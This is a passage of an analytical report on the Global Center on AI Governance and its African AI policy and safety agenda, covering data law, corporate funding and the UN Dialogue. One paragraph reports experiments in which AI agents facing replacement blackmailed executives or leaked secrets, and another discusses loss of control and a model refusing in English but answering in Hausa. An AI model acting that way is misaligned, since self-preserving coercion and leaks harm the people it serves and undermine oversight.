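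The lost year does practical harm, but the trader kept her rights under the data protection act throughout. A national AI policy would not usually give her new rights unless Parliament turned it into law.

### Could Kenya enforce an AI law?

In 2026, Adeleke plans to address the problem of national AI strategies that lack force. One planned report will examine what African governments prioritize in their strategies, whether their commitments are ready to carry out, and how seriously they treat equity. The center also plans papers on technology and justice with the funder Luminate, and a report on AI and jobs in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria with CSIS, an American think tank.

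The most relevant project is a study with CIPIT of whether enforceable AI laws are feasible in Africa, using Kenya as the test case. Germany's development agency, GIZ, is funding it. The partners will also write a toolkit to help officials design such laws, although the study has not yet shown that they are feasible. The center's repository listed nothing from the project in April 2026, and Adeleke's message describes it as future work.

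Kenya is a good country to study because its regulator issues fines and its courts have already stopped an AI service. Tech Hive Advisory reports that the government is also preparing a policy on AI and emerging technologies, while a separate draft policy proposes a law covering non-personal data and a national council for data and new technologies. A useful study would show which body should enforce an AI law, what enforcement would cost, and how Kenya could compel a foreign developer to hand over evidence.

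### Light rules, binding law and Europe's example

People who want to start with light rules argue that African AI companies are small, that compliance is expensive and that officials don't yet know enough to write good law. At a forum in June 2025, Meta's representative warned against over-regulation and asked for data rules that match across the continent, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* (2025). Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, suit this approach. Mozambique is setting one up with help from the UN's telecommunications agency.

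The argument about cost has some force, since a strict law with a weak regulator mostly burdens honest local companies. But if states wait to regulate, people harmed by AI in the meantime may have no legal claim, and foreign suppliers can become established in schools and hospitals on their own terms.

Supporters of binding law can point to the center's index, in which only about a fifth of African frameworks are legally enforceable. Whitehead (2026) argues in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* for putting rules into the new policy from the start. Mozambique, Rwanda and Tanzania are going further by creating dedicated AI authorities. But a new authority risks competing with the data regulator for the same few specialists.

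Nigeria's Senate is reviewing the Data Protection Act, and the regulator is considering amendments to cover AI. For most states, amending data protection law looks like the best first step. Useful amendments would create a duty to notify people of automated decisions, define real human review and set rules for government data sharing, and an existing authority could enforce them. States would still need a separate AI act for risks that don't involve personal data.

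A third group objects that African governments copy European law. They are largely right about data protection. South Africa's Section 71 closely follows Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive, including its examples of work performance, creditworthiness and reliability, and it has the same "solely" gap. In 2023 the EU's top court narrowed that gap by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. South African courts don't have to follow that ruling, so it doesn't narrow the gap there.

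Countries do have good reasons to borrow, though. Kenya is in the final stage of talks on an EU decision that would let personal data flow there from Europe without extra safeguards, and having a law similar to the EU's makes such a decision easier. Countries can also adapt what they copy. South Africa's act protects companies' information as well as people's, which EU data protection law generally doesn't. The more serious problem is that European rules are designed for a well-staffed regulator. Niger and Lesotho show what can happen to such rules without one.

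The center's report on AI governance in Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye, published in February 2026, is closest to the call for matching rules. Its working group compared approaches that put security, innovation, rights or development first, and looked for ways to balance innovation with safety and help countries cooperate. Countries could agree on a high standard, so matching rules need not mean copying Europe or weakening protection. But the word "alignment" in the report's title doesn't specify which standard countries should align with.

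### Work for Google and Meta

Meta's public policy team for the region commissioned that report. Google commissioned the training playbook and model frameworks for sandboxes, AI testing and cross-border data protection. The center's account of the Google work also lists a white paper on cloud policy. Google also funded a course on the economics of AI in Africa. Ololade Shyllon, Meta's director of privacy and data policy for the region, sits on the center's advisory board.

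The objection is that companies with a direct interest in the rules are paying for the advice given to the people who write and enforce them. The Information Regulator has to police companies such as Google, which sells cloud services. Even if Google never edits the advice, it can influence the agenda by funding work on regulatory sandboxes and data flows but not on, say, how to investigate a large platform.

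The Global Center on AI Governance discloses both commissions and Shyllon's job in its annual report. But it lists Google and Meta as "partners" and reserves "funders" for public agencies, foundations and Luminate. When it describes the commissions, it doesn't give the sums or say whether the companies could comment on drafts. It doesn't directly answer the objection, though Adams writes that the center is becoming a "rigorous, independent" institution. Canadian and British public money supports its main projects, so it doesn't depend only on technology companies.

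There is no clear sign that the money changed the center's conclusions. The Meta report takes up cross-border cooperation, which Meta's representative asked for in 2025, but African regulators want common rules too. In 2024, before the Google commissions of 2025, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues criticised DeepMind's use of patient data. A month after the Meta report, the center published a critical report on technology and justice, although Luminate paid for it. The center could answer much of the objection by publishing its contracts with Google and Meta, including any terms that let the companies review the texts.

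## What do Adeleke and the center ask of international AI policy and AI safety?

An African regulator can fine a local lender but has little power over the American and Chinese companies that build the most capable AI models. The center therefore takes its larger requests to international bodies. It wants AI safety to cover the harms Africans already face. It also asks for an African institute that can test models, money for computing power, and global bans on AI uses that violate human rights. These are shared positions, since Adeleke signed the main safety paper with 24 other people and leads the Observatory that sent the requests to the United Nations.

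### A wider meaning of AI safety

"AI safety" often means preventing advanced models from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly. It begins with the risks of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, including "existential" risks to humanity's survival. But the definition it adopts covers significant threats from AI "to the security of both humanity and the environment", which is broad enough to include lost jobs and electronic waste.

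Samuel Segun, a senior researcher at the center, led the paper, which came out in August 2025. Adeleke is the seventh of its 25 authors. Seven of them work at the center, and one works at Canada's International Development Research Centre, which funds the center.

The authors sort harms into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, the three categories used in the International AI Safety Report 2025, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

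Malicious use gets the most space. Police in Uganda say facial recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there worry about what else the government will do with the cameras. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and steal mobile money. Abusers make fake intimate images of women and target journalists and politicians during elections.

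The malfunctions occur mostly because AI systems are poorly suited to local conditions. Developers train models mainly on European and American data, so the models may be less accurate in African clinics and schools, and a diagnostic tool is no use during a power cut. The systemic risks listed are the loss of call-centre jobs, data centres' water consumption and the discarded hardware that ends up at dumps such as Agbogbloshie in Accra.

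Segun and colleagues claim that AI-altered audio and bots worsened ethnic tensions in Kenya's 2022 election, but they cite a BBC article about misinformation on academic qualifications, published a month before the vote, which is weak support for a claim about AI. Their evidence on facial recognition is much stronger. They cite a 2018 study that found error rates of 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women, and they acknowledge that the systems in that study did not come from Africa.

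### Why African conditions make harms worse

The paper's main argument is that the same AI system does more damage where institutions are weak. For example, a remote village may have no official nearby to contradict a fake video that blames one ethnic group for a killing. If the video is in Oromo, the platform's filters may not recognise it as incitement, so it circulates for longer where the police may be slow to protect anyone. Segun and colleagues point to Ethiopia, where hate speech on social media worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray war.

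The paper makes a similar argument about jobs. Kenya and Ghana attracted outsourced office work partly because they had many available workers. Automation reduces that advantage, and their governments can do less than rich ones to support people who lose their jobs. The paper cites a World Economic Forum forecast that India and sub-Saharan Africa will supply about two-thirds of new workers in the coming years.

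Africa also has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. This makes it hard for African researchers to run large automated tests on frontier models, so they often have to trust tests that other people design and run.

Governments have done little about any of this. In the 2024 edition of the center's index, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability. Kenya was the only one with evidence under all three of the index's pillars, but its government framework was a digital masterplan that called for a future AI plan.

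### Five pillars

Segun and colleagues propose five measures:

1. Governments would base AI safety on human rights, with strong laws against misuse and a say for affected communities in how developers design systems.
2. An African AI Safety Institute would test locally built models, study risks in the region and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. In 2025 Kenya was the only African member of the international network of such institutes.
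3. Schools, universities and civil society groups would teach people how AI works and how to judge whether content is fake.
4. An early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio. Researchers would build tests in more than 25 African languages to check its accuracy.
5. The African Union would hold a safety forum every year for at least ten years. The forum would publish an annual report, draft model rules and bargain with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states.

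The institute and the language tests are the most useful, because African states cannot easily buy either from abroad. The forum's collective bargaining is also promising, since a supplier can ignore one small country more easily than 55 acting together. The paper gives no costs for any of the five proposals.

The early warning system could do real harm. The paper warns earlier that African governments may use AI to watch their opponents, and mentions Nigeria's attempt to get access to Twitter's systems to delete posts. Yet it proposes monitoring messages in real time for "incendiary narratives" and alerting the authorities, without explaining who would run the system or how to stop a government from treating a protest as incitement. An independent operator limited to public posts would be safer.

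The center has started on parts of the plan. It set up the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town, and Adams leads the Hub with Jonathan Shock of that university. The center describes training, policy work and a project in which community organisations help build a register of AI harms to women and girls. It doesn't mention tests of frontier models, so the Hub isn't yet the institute proposed in the paper.

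The center is also a founding partner of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which 15 organisations launched at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. They plan joint research and community-led assessments of AI harms.

### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

The African paper borrows its categories from the International AI Safety Report but leaves out two of that report's most serious risks. One is biological and chemical attacks, which the international report lists under malicious use. The other is loss of control, which it lists under malfunction and which means that AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it. Segun and colleagues include "loss of control" in a heading, but the text below it is about armed drones, military contractors without oversight and armed groups that might capture AI-enabled weapons, all cases in which a person, though the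 wrong one, still controls the machine.

There is a good case for putting the omitted risks first, because a pandemic engineered with a model's help can't be reversed the way a lender can reverse a refusal. The international report found that some experts thought loss of control implausible and others thought it likely. Some thought that even a modest chance deserved attention because the result could be so bad. The report also noted that capabilities can advance suddenly, so a government that waits for clear proof may act too late. Legal remedies are a poor answer to this kind of harm because they mostly come after it.

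Africans have as much reason to care about these risks as anyone, since a pandemic would hit countries with weak hospitals especially hard. Cecil Abungu, who co-wrote the African paper, also co-wrote a 2024 paper on why countries in the Global South need to care about highly capable AI. A few companies build the leading models, so an effective rule for those companies would also protect people in countries with no AI regulator.

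The case has become stronger since the international report came out in January 2025. That June, Anthropic published experiments in which models from several developers, working as agents in simulated companies, sometimes blackmailed executives or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. In July 2026, a UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). By September, leading researchers and AI executives were issuing public warnings but disagreed over whether to slow development, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

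Segun and colleagues cite Anthropic's experiments, but only to support their doubt that the current design of language models can overcome problems such as unreliable mathematics. Models have since improved enormously at mathematics, which weakens the case for that doubt. People who expect models to stay weak will also tend to underestimate what strong ones could do.

The two agendas conflict over access to the technology. The center wants more computing power in the Global South, wider use of AI and access to open-source tools. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe may want to slow the growth of computing power and keep the most capable models closed, because developers can't recall a model after publishing it. Segun and colleagues also warn that terrorist groups could use open models. The agendas also compete for specialists, and most African governments have very few.

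The two agendas need many of the same institutions, though. Suppose a model refuses to explain in English how to make a nerve agent but answers the same question in Hausa. A laboratory that tests only in English would miss the flaw, and anyone with a translation tool could exploit it. An African institute with Hausa speakers, computing power and access to the model could find it, and the same staff could check whether a health chatbot gives safe advice in Hausa. Both agendas also need incident reporting and independent checks on developers' claims.

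Governments that host the leading developers should put severe risks first, because they can regulate the models at their source. A ministry in Accra has more power over fraud, surveillance and unsafe medical tools, so it makes sense for it to start there. The African agenda would still be better if it explicitly required its proposed institute to test for catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

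### Fifty generative AI projects

The center also has evidence on how AI works in poorer countries. In 2023 the Gates Foundation launched a programme that gave more than $7.5 million to 50 generative AI projects in low- and middle-income countries in Africa, Asia and South America. A network of experts led by the center advised the projects on ethics and gender, and gathered evidence as they worked.

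The resulting report, *The Role of Generative AI in Addressing Development Challenges in LMICs*, examines whether generative AI is useful for social and economic problems in low- and middle-income countries, whether it is safe there, and what keeps people from using it safely and fairly. In its annual report, the Global Center on AI Governance calls the findings "critically important" but doesn't state them.

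The center is a little more specific about a related 2026 paper in *Nature Computational Science*, which draws on the experience of researchers using generative AI for such problems. It reports great potential for development, but also significant barriers to building fair, locally adapted systems where resources are scarce. This partly answers the questions about usefulness and barriers, but not the one about safety. The center's announcement doesn't name the paper's almost 70 authors, so it doesn't show whether Adeleke is one of them.

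A study like this is better at finding obstacles than at measuring benefits. The foundation chose projects it hoped would succeed, so their record can't show how often generative AI helps in general. The center's network also advised the projects it was studying, which gave it some stake in their success. A stronger test would compare clinics or schools that use a tool against similar ones that don't, and include the cost. The models have also changed a great deal since 2023.

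### Flexible rules and red lines

The center took its requests to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all member states. The African Observatory on Responsible AI sent a written submission after consulting more than 40 people, including academics, human rights officials, four Meta employees and one from Google. Adeleke is listed as an attendee, but the submission has no named author.

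The Observatory asks the Dialogue to avoid "granular, prescriptive rules" and to collect good practices and flexible frameworks that African states can adapt. It also wants "redlines", uses of AI that no state or company may pursue, ideally set out in a global convention on AI and human and peoples' rights. Its other requests include a global fund for computing power in the Global South, commitments from technology companies, and a way for people to seek redress when AI harms them across borders.

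A South African inquiry examined alleged racial discrimination by medical schemes. The Observatory concludes from it that rules aimed mainly at states can miss the corporations that hold the power. This conclusion fits Adeleke's view of corporate duties.

Flexible frameworks and red lines can coexist if the red lines are few and precise. A treaty could, for example, ban social scoring by governments but let Kenya and Ghana write different rules on credit scoring. Human rights law already works this way in places, banning torture absolutely but letting each state organise its own police.

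However, the Observatory doesn't list the uses it would ban, and a precise ban needs some of the detail the Observatory wants to avoid. For example, the drafters of a ban on mass surveillance would have to decide whether it covers Uganda's police cameras. The Observatory also wants the UN to mandate enforceable minimum standards for developing and deploying AI. Such standards are harder to reconcile with flexibility, because an inspector can't enforce a testing standard, for instance, without detailed rules about what to test and what counts as a pass.

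A convention would bind only the states that joined it, and those most likely to break it could stay out. The Council of Europe already has a treaty on AI and human rights that countries outside Europe can join. The Observatory doesn't mention this treaty or explain what a new one would add. The best argument for a new one is probably that it could draw on the peoples' rights in the African Charter, though states have ratified the Charter itself and then neglected it.

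### What the July 2026 Dialogue did

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Observatory's written contribution was one of about 1,600, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening.

The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, released on 8 September, rather than a treaty. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise and its wider implications, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights, especially the protection of children, and international cooperation. None of the four refers to red lines or a convention.

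Governments were divided over human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that the statement by the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did refer to human rights law. Nearly all African states belong to the Group of 77, so the center has yet to persuade many of the governments it most wants to represent. *Dialogue as Governance* suggests that access to AI technology and the ability to govern it are a likelier basis for agreement. If that is right, the fund for computing power has better prospects than the convention. One of the article's three authors, Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, appears to have attended the Observatory's consultation.

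Red lines still have support elsewhere. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions asked the co-chairs to name specific uses of AI that should be banned or placed under a moratorium. Their list includes biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that meaningfully helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The list is more useful than the Observatory's general request because governments can argue about each item. It also includes a catastrophic risk alongside everyday rights violations, which the African safety paper doesn't do.

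Senior UN officials have made related proposals. Secretary-General António Guterres stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to a session co-chair quoted in a United Nations transcript. In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines, independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Governments can take up these ideas at the next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

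### Seats on international bodies

Adeleke sits on a technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional society in computing, and chairs its Africa subcommittee. He and Adams also belong to an expert group at the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, which works to make countries' AI rules compatible. The group contributes to discussions convened by the UN's digital technology office.

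The Global Center on AI Governance says such appointments help it "shape AI policy", but in describing these two, it doesn't identify a decision that Adeleke changed. In their summary, the co-chairs endorse "interoperable approaches", which the Observatory had requested and which are the expert group's subject. But many governments at the Dialogue also asked for closer coordination of their rules, so the wording doesn't show that Adeleke or the center influenced the summary. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after one of them commented on it, or an official who credits their advice.
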